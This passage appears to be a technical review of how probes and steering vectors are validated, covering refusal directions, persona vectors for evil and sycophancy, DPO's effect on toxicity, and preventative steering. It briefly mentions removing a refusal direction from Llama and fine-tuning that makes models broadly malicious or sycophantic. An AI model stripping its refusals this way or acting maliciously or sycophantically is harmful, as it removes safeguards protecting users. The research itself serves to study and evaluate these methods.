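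Next, they trained a second probe to separate the false alarms from ordinary pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. They then tested it on real horses, and repeated the process for the other objects. These second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes. The two directions for each object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room.

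Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of what ordinary probes learn is spurious correlation. However, part of the resemblance between the two probes arises because the second was trained on pictures selected using the first. Even if the first probe's direction were flawless and its false alarms came from random variation, the second probe's direction would be similar to it, and its accuracy on real horses would be above chance. This problem is related to the double dipping that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in brain imaging.

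The synthetic pictures in the paper do not have this problem. When the researchers generated an image to activate the "car" probe as strongly as possible, it contained what looked like vegetation and stretches of road. They then removed the false-alarm direction from the car direction, using the same arithmetic that removes a direction from an activation. In an image generated for the corrected direction, the road and vegetation were far less prominent. Nobody would want "car" to include vegetation, but training a probe does not exclude it if it helps predict the label.

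### Equally accurate scores that measure different things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a small example why no accuracy test can detect this problem reliably. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and let N be the same for the food. Now compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

If α is 0.5, reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.5 on s₂, and all others get 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that does not, so both have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes s₂ and leaves s₁ the same.

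The same problem would distort a comparison before and after training. If fine-tuning changed N but not T, the average of s₂ would shift by α times the change in N. Researchers who had named s₂ after T would report that training had changed T, and their probe's perfect accuracy would seem to support their conclusion.

Klein measured the size of α in practice, using 70 ordinary directions per setting that differed only in layer and estimator. N is the nuisance, Klein's term for an attribute distinct from the target that may correlate with it. In the probes' training data, target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. Klein then took texts in which an edit had changed only the nuisance, such as a surgeon's biography with the pronouns and first name swapped, and kept those that two language models judged clean. For directions statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC, the table gives the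 resulting shift as a percentage of the gap between the two target classes.

| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen2.5-7B | Shift in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for service | Praise for food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 3–12% | 2–11% |

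In the top row, scores along some of the best available "service" directions moved more than four-fifths of the way from bad service to good when only the food changed. Accuracy did not reliably show which directions had this problem, since its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting.

The two rows on product reviews show that the problem comes from Klein's training sample. Reviewers use the first person about equally often in negative reviews (66%) and positive ones (68%), whereas negation is much more common in negative reviews. Yet the probes absorbed first-person wording at least as much as negation, because both nuisances correlated equally strongly with the target in that sample. When Klein trained on balanced data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared, though in the restaurant reviews some good directions for Qwen still moved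 by up to 28%.

Changing the last two decisions in the opening table also helped. Picking the most accurate direction for service in Qwen gave an average food shift of 69%. Picking the direction that did best on reviews where food and service disagreed reduced the shift to 54%, and adding candidate directions with the food component removed reduced it to 34%. For surgeons and nurses, the figures were 22%, 13% and 3%. AUROC never fell by more than 0.012 on average.

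These tests cover only nuisances that someone thought to name. Klein treats passing them as necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a direction measures a concept. The edits are also imperfect, since agreement between the two judges was only poor to moderate. And the measurements show what a score responds to in a text, which may differ from what the model does with the information.

### Reading a concept and changing it

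The direction that changes the model's behaviour most when used for steering can be a poor one for reading, mostly for geometric reasons. Steering therefore doesn't settle which direction to choose.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the concept (0 or 1) plus some background noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the concept, so the reading direction is (1, −1). But examples with and without the concept differ, on average, only in the first number, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which the concept does not affect.

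Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, turn these two answers into the ends of a continuous family:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

Δμ is the difference in means, and I is the identity matrix. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much the activation's numbers vary, individually and together, among examples with the same label. The researcher sets the number λ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on combinations of numbers that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label. As λ grows, this correction weakens and the direction approaches the difference in means. As λ shrinks toward zero, the correction reaches its full effect, and if Σ has an inverse, the direction approaches that of a classical method called the Fisher discriminant.

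In the two-number example, if the noise has variance 1, w(λ) is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). The table assumes normally distributed noise.

| λ | Direction | AUROC for reading | Part of a unit push that lies along Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 10 | (1.00, −0.09) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A short calculation shows that this is general. If a fraction p of the examples have the concept, the covariance of all activations together is Σ + p(1 − p) Δμ Δμᵀ. Multiplying it by the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

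Δμ + p(1 − p) Δμ (Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ) = [1 + p(1 − p) Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ] Δμ

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the result points along Δμ. When the probe's score rises from one example to another, the activations therefore tend to move along the difference in means rather than along the probe's weights.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma series, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. Steering harder disturbs everything the model does, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They give λ in units of τ, the average variance per number within a class. Reading worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Along the plain difference in means, the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between 10τ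 and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference in means.

For truthfulness, the direction that read the concept best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and an intermediate direction beat both, with an effect 27% to 56% larger than that of the difference in means. Most or all of the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared when the texts used for reading and steering were of the same kind. The gap between the best reading direction and the best steering direction was more robust, appearing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

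Persona vectors are differences in means, and researchers use them for both steering and reading. Sadeghi and Becker warn against reusing a probe for steering without testing it. The same warning should apply to reusing a steering vector as a probe, because a vector that steers successfully can have an AUROC as low as 0.60.

### Which direction is "refusal"?

The contrast set can matter more than the estimator. Joad and colleagues sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then computed differences in means between the groups, using Gemma 2 9B's activations from just before the response.

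| Contrast | What differs between the halves | Cosine with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Harm and refusal | |
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Refusal | about 0.47 |
| Refused harmless − answered harmless | Refusal | about 0.10 |

A cosine of 0.10 means that the directions in the top and bottom rows are about 84 degrees apart, or nearly unrelated. Sampling noise explains little of this low cosine. When Joad and colleagues recomputed the top direction from random sets of 32 requests per group, its average cosine with a version built from thousands was 0.96. The bottom direction was less stable, but averaging over many samples only raised its cosine with the top one to about 0.12. The choice of dataset matters more. The cosine rose to 0.39 when the top direction was built from XSTest, a set of requests designed to expose needless refusals.

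What papers call the refusal direction usually comes from the contrast in the top row. Du and colleagues, for instance, used harmful and harmless requests to find the refusal direction they removed from Llama. But these two sets of requests differ in harm as well as in refusal, and Joad and colleagues take the low cosine as a sign that the resulting direction is specific to harmful against harmless requests and is not a general axis of refusal. The two contrasts that hold harm fixed are better candidates for the name, though their directions also differ from each other, with a cosine of about 0.28.

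Depending on which of these vectors it used, a study could report that training reduced a model's refusal or left it intact, and either report would accurately describe its measurement. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmless requests while it continues to refuse harmful ones. The projection on the bottom direction would probably fall. The projection on the top one could stay the same or even rise, because a shift must lie within about 6 degrees of one direction to guarantee the same sign on the other.

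Steering with different directions can have nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues built 11 directions of the type in the table's top row, using different kinds of requests, including hate speech, legal advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. Typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. In Gemma, each direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests to at least 92%. The main exception was the direction from incomplete questions, which left Qwen's refusal rate unchanged at 50%.

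The refusals differed in their wording. When steered along the direction from questions that treat it as human, Gemma explained every time that it was an AI and could not do such things. When steered along the direction from incomplete questions, it mostly said that it did not understand. The refusal rate alone does not capture this difference. It also cannot distinguish the directions when steering is so strong that they all reach the maximum rate. At a weaker setting in Gemma, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction.

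The 11 directions are nearly interchangeable when added, but removing them showed that each covers only a small part of refusal. On a mixed set of requests that Gemma normally refused, removing any one direction stopped at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of request together stopped 81%. To explain both results, Joad and colleagues propose a shared core of internal features plus others specific to a style or subject. That explanation fits, but it also means that what gets called "the refusal direction" depends on which mixture of refusals went into the contrast set.

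### Evil or dread?

The evil persona vector has had an unusually direct test of this kind. Researchers rebuilt it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using Anthropic's code, prompts, layer and judge. The rebuilt vector passed the usual checks. When they steered the model with it, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the responses 92.89 out of 100 for evil on average. They also fed those responses to the unmodified model, averaged the layer 20 activations over each response, and projected the averages onto the vector. The evil responses lay much further along it than ordinary ones.

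They then tried to get the model to explain the vector. When they steered it and asked it to describe itself, its answers were somewhat incoherent, so they taught it a new word instead. They added one token to the vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. The training examples paired steered responses with normal ones, so that the word would stand for whatever steering added. Afterwards they could ask the model to use the word, define it or list synonyms.

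The model's definitions of the word trained on steered responses had little or nothing to do with evil. A summary of many answers described a kind of masochistic existential dread. When the researchers instead trained a word on the original evil responses, which came from instructions rather than steering, the model described it as evil in the ordinary sense. The word trained on steered responses still produced text that scored 80.21 for evil, and this text projected more than two standard deviations higher on the evil vector than the steered responses did.

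A model's definition of a new word is weak evidence about a vector. In the next and most important step, the researchers dropped both the steering and the new word and instructed the model to be dreadful but not evil. Asked for advice on becoming powerful, it wrote gloomily that power is a mirage in an uncaring cosmos. Such responses projected about as strongly on the evil vector as the steered ones, but the judge gave them an average evil score of 18.71, compared with 92.89 for the steered responses.

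This is Klein's s₂ in a language model. The instruction raised dread and kept evil low, but the "evil" score still rose. The judge had also filtered the responses used to make the vector, so agreement between the judge and the vector would be unimpressive. A shared error cannot easily explain their disagreement here.

The other two traits gave weaker results. The word for sycophancy was "warmth", and responses that were warm but not sycophantic again projected strongly on the sycophancy vector. Their sycophancy score fell from 89.13 to 55.37, a large drop, but 55.37 is still fairly sycophantic by the judge's standard. The word for hallucination was "mysticism". Mystical responses also projected strongly, but their hallucination score did not drop much. They tended to correct the user's false claim and then play along with it, for example by imagining a meeting between John F. Kennedy and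 aliens after stating that none took place. The judge counted this as hallucination, which the researchers thought debatable.

They also point out that the comparison was uneven. The dreadful responses came from one detailed prompt, while the contrast set for the evil vector came from five fairly plain ones, and a detailed prompt may push activations further regardless of what it describes. For a fairer comparison, they wrote one detailed prompt for responses that were evil but not dreadful. These responses also projected strongly, though slightly less than the dreadful ones.

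The researchers conclude that the vector is better described as a dread vector that leads to evil when the model expresses it freely, but the fairer comparison supports a weaker claim. If evil without dread and dread without evil both score high, the vector responds to both, and a small difference between two prompts is weak evidence for which comes first. The test does show that text with very little evil in it can have a high projection on this vector. Fine-tuning that made a model's prose darker could therefore register as a rise in evil.

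Readers who commented on the experiment disagreed about what went wrong. One objected to the contrast set, arguing that people who do evil mostly talk like everyone else, perhaps with a little more sanctimony, whereas the model's "evil" responses sound like a drama student playing a villain. If so, the vector may accurately summarize its examples, but the examples don't represent evil well. Fixing this would require a contrast set in which malicious people speak plainly and melodramatic people mean no harm, much like Klein's balanced training data.

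For sycophancy, another commenter blamed the name. What people call sycophancy in chatbots may largely be a wish to please and avoid conflict. Sofroniew and colleagues' work suggests this, since strengthening the "loving" vector in Claude made it more sycophantic. In that case, "warmth" would reveal something about the trait rather than an error in the vector. A more sceptical reader doubted that a newly trained word would describe anything faithfully, and asked how strange the responses might be in all the dimensions that a single projection ignores. That objection weakens the dread interpretation but does not affect the gap between 18.71 and 92.89, because the model produced neither set of responses with the new word.

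### Vectors that depend on the persona

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model in its default role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts them again after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends materially on the persona, and the differences are consistent across traits. Vectors from different personas also steer the model differently and vary in how well they work as probes. According to the paper, probes built on the default assistant may degrade as a model moves away from that role, which is when people would most want to monitor it.

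Some directions still seem to work when the persona changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trains probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model will choose. It reports a preference vector that tracks the model's choices as they shift across a range of prompts and situations. The two results are compatible, because a model could use one direction for "what I would choose" under every persona while representing assertiveness differently in a pirate and a librarian. Researchers have to test each trait vector separately to find out whether it carries over between personas.

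To explain training, researchers must therefore make a seventh decision in addition to the six in the table, which is what role the model plays while they collect the contrast set. Fine-tuning can change that role without any instruction in the prompt. A vector extracted from the original assistant may then measure the trait less accurately in the fine-tuned model, even if it measured it well in the original.

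## Toxicity training explained with a toxicity probe

Two papers used the same kind of toxicity probe to study the same training method and reached different conclusions about how it works. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, argued that training leaves a small set of toxic neurons intact and teaches the model to bypass them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored, found that those neurons account for only a small part of the effect. The later paper is convincing on that point, but its own explanation still depends on the probe.

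### Direct preference optimization

Both papers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip both steps.

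The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from a trade-off. The model should earn a high reward r but stay close to a frozen copy of its original self, called the reference model. The best compromise is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, β sets how much closeness to the reference model counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

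r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward. DPO assumes that people prefer y₊ to y₋ with probability σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ is the same function as in a logistic probe. Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves the loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the rejected response a million times less likely without changing the probability of the preferred one lowers the loss to 0.22. Only the pairs determine what the model learns to avoid, so their source matters.

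### The bypass explanation

Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. They trained a linear probe to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using 561,808 labelled comments from a competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The probe's input was the last layer's activation, averaged over a comment's tokens. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

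They then used the probe to find neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has a block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors, a key k and a value v. When an activation x arrives, the neuron adds m·v to the residual stream, where

m = g(k · x)

The coefficient m is a single number. The function g passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged and maps negative ones to zero or just below it. Lee and colleagues ranked all the value vectors by their cosine similarity with the probe and called the top 128 toxic. Many of these vectors make swear words more likely, while others promote insults such as "arrogant" and "delusional".

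To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text and scored its continuations with Perspective, an automated toxicity detector. GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe direction from the last layer lowered the average to 0.245, while using DPO instead lowered it to 0.208.

DPO had barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons fired less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift that moved the residual stream out of the regions where those neurons' keys respond. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the capacity for toxic text without removing it. They tested this by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10, and toxicity returned to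 0.458. In the conference version of the paper, they also studied Llama 2 7B, whose neurons have an extra gate, and found that the model uses the gates to "turn off" the toxic vectors.

### Training examples generated with the probe

Lee and colleagues also produced the 24,576 pairs for DPO. They prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and used its normal continuations as the preferred responses. For the rejected responses they used PPLM, a technique that steers a model with a classifier, in this case the toxicity probe. As GPT-2 wrote, PPLM kept shifting its activations in the direction that raised the probe's score.

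The rejected responses are therefore what GPT-2 writes when PPLM pushes it towards text that the probe scores as toxic. DPO trained the model to make such text less likely, and the researchers then found less activity in neurons they had chosen for their similarity to the probe. The training data made that result likely. If the probe had mainly captured swearing, the rejected texts would have been full of swearing, DPO would have suppressed it, and the neurons that promote swear words would have fired less. The paper could still have reported the same findings about "toxicity".

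This is less circular than penalizing the projection directly. DPO trains on the text of each response and never uses the probe, so it could have made the rejected responses unlikely without reducing the activation of the probe's neurons. The drop in toxicity on the test prompts does not depend on the probe either, since Perspective scored only the text. The shared probe mostly limits how far the explanation generalizes, because pairs that people had written or judged might have changed other neurons. The two responses in each pair may also differ in more than toxicity, because the preferred one is the model's own most likely continuation and the rejected one was generated with altered activations.

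*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) gives some evidence that how much of a model's representation of toxicity survives DPO depends partly on where the preferences come from. It compared DPO on preferences from a text classifier, from one probe, and from ten probes. Toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.11 with the classifier and to 0.14–0.15 with the probes. After training on probe preferences, probes held out from the training could still easily detect toxicity from the activations, with an AUROC of 0.938 in the one-probe condition and 0.994 in the ten-probe condition. The paper argues that training on a text classifier's preferences, unlike training on a probe's, gives a model no incentive to keep toxicity readable.

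### Patching the toxic neurons

The first challenge to the bypass explanation came from Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the revision. They pointed out that amplifying seven neurons can make a model toxic whether or not DPO had worked by dampening them. Just doubling the keys raised toxicity to 0.487, above the level before DPO. They also tried switching off toxic neurons in the original model. Even when they set the 1,000 most toxic of those that normally fire positively to zero, toxicity fell only to 0.320, compared with 0.208 after DPO, and the model's general language ability got noticeably worse.

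Their main tool was activation patching, which means copying internal values from one model or run into another and observing how the output changes. In the 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues took the original model, chose a set of neurons, and fixed each one's coefficient at its average value after DPO. Everything else in the model could respond as usual. If T is the toxicity score, the share of DPO's effect that a set of neurons reproduces is

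(T before − T patched) / (T before − T after DPO)

They trained a new probe for each of four models and defined toxic neurons as the 256 whose value vectors were most similar to the probe.

| Model | Before | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
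| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

A narrower definition included a neuron only if GPT-4o classified at least one of the ten tokens closest to its value vector as toxic. Between 3 and 59 neurons per model met this definition, and patching them reproduced 0.4% to 19.7% of the effect.

The share for GPT-2 depends a good deal on how a toxic neuron is defined and how the effect is measured. The last two figures below are derived from the published scores.

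| Neurons counted as toxic | Measure of the effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 59 with a toxic token | Detoxify score | 20% |
| 256 most similar to the probe | Detoxify score | 24% |
| All dampened neurons aligned with the probe | Projection on the probe | 32% |
| All dampened neurons aligned with the probe | Detoxify score | 41% |
| All dampened neurons aligned with the probe | Perspective score | 48% |

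Detoxify is another automated classifier. The 32% is a share of the total decrease in projection, before subtracting the increases. Every row of the table contradicts the claim that a few toxic neurons explain DPO, even though the bottom three rows include thousands of neurons.

The other neurons don't necessarily contribute the remaining 76% or 97%, because the effects of patching separate groups may not add up to the effect of patching them together. When Yang and colleagues patched four groups of GPT-2's neurons one at a time in the 2024 experiments, the reductions in toxicity added up to 0.199, but patching all four together reduced toxicity by 0.339. One likely reason is that a small change in activations often doesn't change which word the model ranks first. In the 2025 paper the models always wrote their top-ranked word, so a set of neurons could have almost no visible effect when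 patched alone but still matter in combination with others.

Using averages is another weakness, because a neuron that fires only just before an insult gets the same coefficient on every token. The 2024 paper acknowledges that prompt-specific values would approximate DPO better. Some of the change after patching might come from holding the neurons constant, and patching in the original model's averages would show how much.

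### Four groups of neurons

If a few neurons are not enough, the rest of the effect must come from elsewhere. To find it, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the probe had changed:

Δᵢ = (mᵢ vᵢ before DPO − mᵢ vᵢ after DPO) · ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe scaled to length 1, and a positive Δ means that the neuron now writes less in the toxic direction. The projection fell for between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose for the rest. In GPT-2, according to the 2024 paper, the decreases summed to 48.0, but the increases cancelled most of this, leaving a net reduction of 7.2.

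They then took the neurons whose projection onto the probe had dropped and sorted them into four groups, by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from the probe and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before DPO.

| Value vector points | Coefficient before DPO | Change in coefficient | Share of these neurons in GPT-2 | Share in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
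| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The bottom row is the least intuitive. Suppose a neuron's value vector has a projection of −0.5 on the probe and a coefficient of −0.10. The two minus signs cancel, so this "anti-toxic" neuron adds 0.05 in the toxic direction. If DPO raises the coefficient to −0.02, the neuron adds only 0.01. Such neurons are common in GPT-2 because 87% of its neurons have a negative average coefficient. Lee and colleagues had considered only the neurons in the top row.

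Yang and colleagues report that DPO shifts each group's coefficients according to how its value vectors are oriented. But that pattern follows almost entirely from the way they formed the groups. DPO hardly changes v, so Δ is approximately

Δᵢ ≈ (mᵢ before − mᵢ after) × (vᵢ · ŵ)

The four groups include only neurons selected for having a positive Δ. A neuron's coefficient must therefore have fallen if vᵢ · ŵ is positive and risen if vᵢ · ŵ is negative. Any direction in activation space, including a random one, would divide the neurons into four groups that behave this way.

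In an appendix, Yang and colleagues run the test on all neurons, without the selection, and find no correlation between the change in a neuron's coefficient and its similarity to the probe (0.001 to 0.004 in the four models). They conclude that the shifts are "largely random", which is hard to reconcile with the main text's description of DPO as delicately balancing opposing effects. Random shifts would produce the near-even split between increases and decreases. The net reduction still needs explaining, and comparing it with the net change along many random directions would show whether it is unusually large.

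The appendix also weakens the original finding. Neurons with high coefficients before DPO tended to have lower ones afterwards, with a correlation of 0.26 in GPT-2, regardless of how similar they were to the probe. So some of the drop that Lee and colleagues saw in toxic neurons might have appeared in any neurons that fired strongly.

The best evidence for the four groups is that patching all of them lowered toxicity below its post-DPO level in GPT-2 (to 0.139) and Mistral (to 0.138), and nearly to that level in Llama and Gemma. However, this patch keeps all the changes that lower the projection and discards all those that raise it. In GPT-2, that is like applying the 48.0 reduction without the 40.8 increase that offsets it, a push more than six times the size of DPO's net effect. Steering against the probe also lowers toxicity, so a large one-sided push should too. Patching the neurons that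 raise the projection increased toxicity in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2. These experiments show that the probe direction affects how toxic the text is, but they are much weaker evidence that DPO works through four groups.

### Replacing the probe

Yang and colleagues did try to do without the probe. They first built an editing method that imitates DPO without training. It sorts neurons by alignment and by the sign of their coefficient, then changes the coefficients slightly in whichever direction lowers the projection. Adjusting 55% of the neurons by 1% made toxicity at least as low as DPO did in all four models, although the continuations matched the original Wikipedia text slightly less well.

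The probe-free variant replaced the probe with the difference between two means of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. One mean covered five swear words and insults, and the other covered "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With 55% of neurons adjusted, this vector reduced toxicity substantially, but in every model it did so less than DPO. With 80% adjusted, it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in every model, but Llama's log perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 1.94 to 5.82.

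This variant needs no labelled comments, so the editing does not use the Jigsaw labels directly. However, the idea for it came from the probes, whose nearest tokens were mostly swear words, and a vector made from five rude words may be closer to profanity than to toxicity in general. More importantly, the experiment shows that small changes spread over many neurons can reduce toxicity, but it does not show that DPO works this way. The analysis of what DPO changed used the original probe.

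Another appendix comes closer to repeating that analysis under a different definition. Yang and colleagues took the value vectors of GPT-2's 128 most toxic neurons and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract three perpendicular directions. The first promotes strong swear words, the second milder insults, and the third sexual terms. Of the model's value vectors, 74.7% pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another. DPO lowered the projection of 74.3% of neurons on one direction and raised it on another.

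Those percentages are almost exactly what chance would give. If a coin toss decided a neuron's sign on each direction, all three signs would agree in two of the eight possible combinations, so 75% of neurons would have conflicting signs. For a typical neuron, the label "toxic" or "anti-toxic" therefore depends on which aspect of toxicity the researchers pick. Yang and colleagues cite these conflicts as a reason to keep the single probe, because they could not form coherent groups without it. But the conflicts could equally be a reason to doubt that the groups exist apart from the probe.

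### Scores trained on the same labels

The remaining check on both explanations is the toxicity score, but the classifier that produces it was probably trained on the same dataset as the probes, Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. The score comes from Detoxify, a set of classifiers from the content-moderation company Unitary. Unitary's *Detoxify endpoints* states that they were trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. The model card Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* lists the first of these, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, as the training data for the original version, which uses the BERT architecture. Yang and colleagues describe their Detoxify model as a BERT model without naming the version, so it was probably the original.

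| Step | Lee and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probe | Trained on Jigsaw comments | Trained on Jigsaw comments |
| Rejected responses for DPO | Generated with GPT-2's probe | The same responses |
| Choice of neurons | Similarity to the probe | Similarity to the probe, or its sign |
| Toxicity score | Perspective | Detoxify, trained on Jigsaw comments |

Perspective is Jigsaw's own tool, so it is not an entirely separate source. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, written by Detoxify's developers, describes the second and third competitions as attempts to address Perspective's limitations. A common developer does not prove that the scores share labels, but a judge unconnected to Jigsaw would have been a better check.

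Shared labels weaken some results more than others. When pushing against the probe lowers the Detoxify score, the probe and Detoxify may agree partly because they were trained on the same comments. But a shared bias is a poor explanation for why patching the neurons closest to the probe barely changes the score, since it should have made the effect look larger. The finding that a few toxic neurons are not enough also holds for GPT-2 under both scores, and it is the most secure result in either paper. The account of the four groups is less secure because it relies on the probe to define the groups and on related labels to confirm them.

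Later work has moved towards broader definitions of toxicity. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) represents it as a subspace, a set of directions shared across layers, and removes that subspace from the model's weights to reduce toxic output. Its baseline is DPO with 2,000 pairs, following the set-up of Lee and colleagues. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), a study of how to make models forget particular abilities, still repeats the older explanation that DPO bypasses toxic regions. Yet when its researchers adapted an existing unlearning method to toxicity, the results were poor. They attribute this to toxicity being spread across layers and changed their own method to act on several layers at once.

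## Preventative steering explained along the vector that is added

Preventative steering adds a trait's persona vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring the trait. Researchers have explained the method by measuring what happens along the same vector. In the toxicity studies, the probe shaped the training data, but here the vector is part of the training run itself. Some changes along it therefore follow from the arithmetic of adding it, whatever the vector is called.

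### Shifts along a vector and scores for a trait

The method came from an observation in Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets that bring out evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Some datasets do so indirectly. For example, a model fine-tuned only on mistaken answers to maths problems showed all three traits.

For each fine-tuned model, they measured how far its activations had shifted along a trait's vector and how strongly its responses expressed the trait. The two correlated at 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Correlations between the score for one trait and the shift along another trait's vector were lower, at 0.34 to 0.86. But 0.86 is still high, so a strong correlation alone does not show that a vector is specific to the trait it is named after.

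The researchers also used the vectors to flag training data in advance. They compared the projection of each training response with that of the model's own response to the same prompt. In a large collection of real conversations, training on the samples with the largest differences increased the trait, and training on those with the smallest usually reduced it. The pattern held even after a language model removed the samples that openly expressed the trait. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the vector detected something that the language model missed when reading the text.

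The correlations are harder to interpret because the vector and the score share an origin. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both the contrasting instructions and the questions from one description of the trait, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses. Grant and colleagues, who give the most detailed explanation of preventative steering, took nearly all their materials from the project's public repository.

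| Part of the study | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| "Evil" vector | Responses to the repository's evil instructions, filtered by a judge |
| Training data | 4,681 responses to evil-inducing prompts, filtered for the strongest expression of the trait |
| Inoculation prompts | The instructions that had elicited the vector's "evil" responses |
| Evil score | The repository's questions and judge prompt |

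If the original description leans towards theatrical cruelty, all four parts will too. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and re-scored 192,000 responses, it did not significantly reverse any of the 5,005 significant differences that GPT-4.1-mini had found between models. The results therefore do not depend on a quirk of one judge, but they may still depend on the repository's definition of "evil".

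### Two ways to keep a trait out

Grant and colleagues applied preventative steering at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At every token of every training example, they added εv to the activation, where v is the "evil" vector and ε sets the strength, usually 2. They left v out when they tested the model.

They compared this with inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated that method in *Inoculation Prompting* with a dataset of maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish." before each training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also fine-tuned models on narrow data such as insecure code, which can make a model broadly malicious. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil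 assistant" greatly reduced that effect.

The usual explanations of the two methods are similar. Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine and says the added vector already supplies the personality change needed to fit the data, so training pushes the model less toward that change. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

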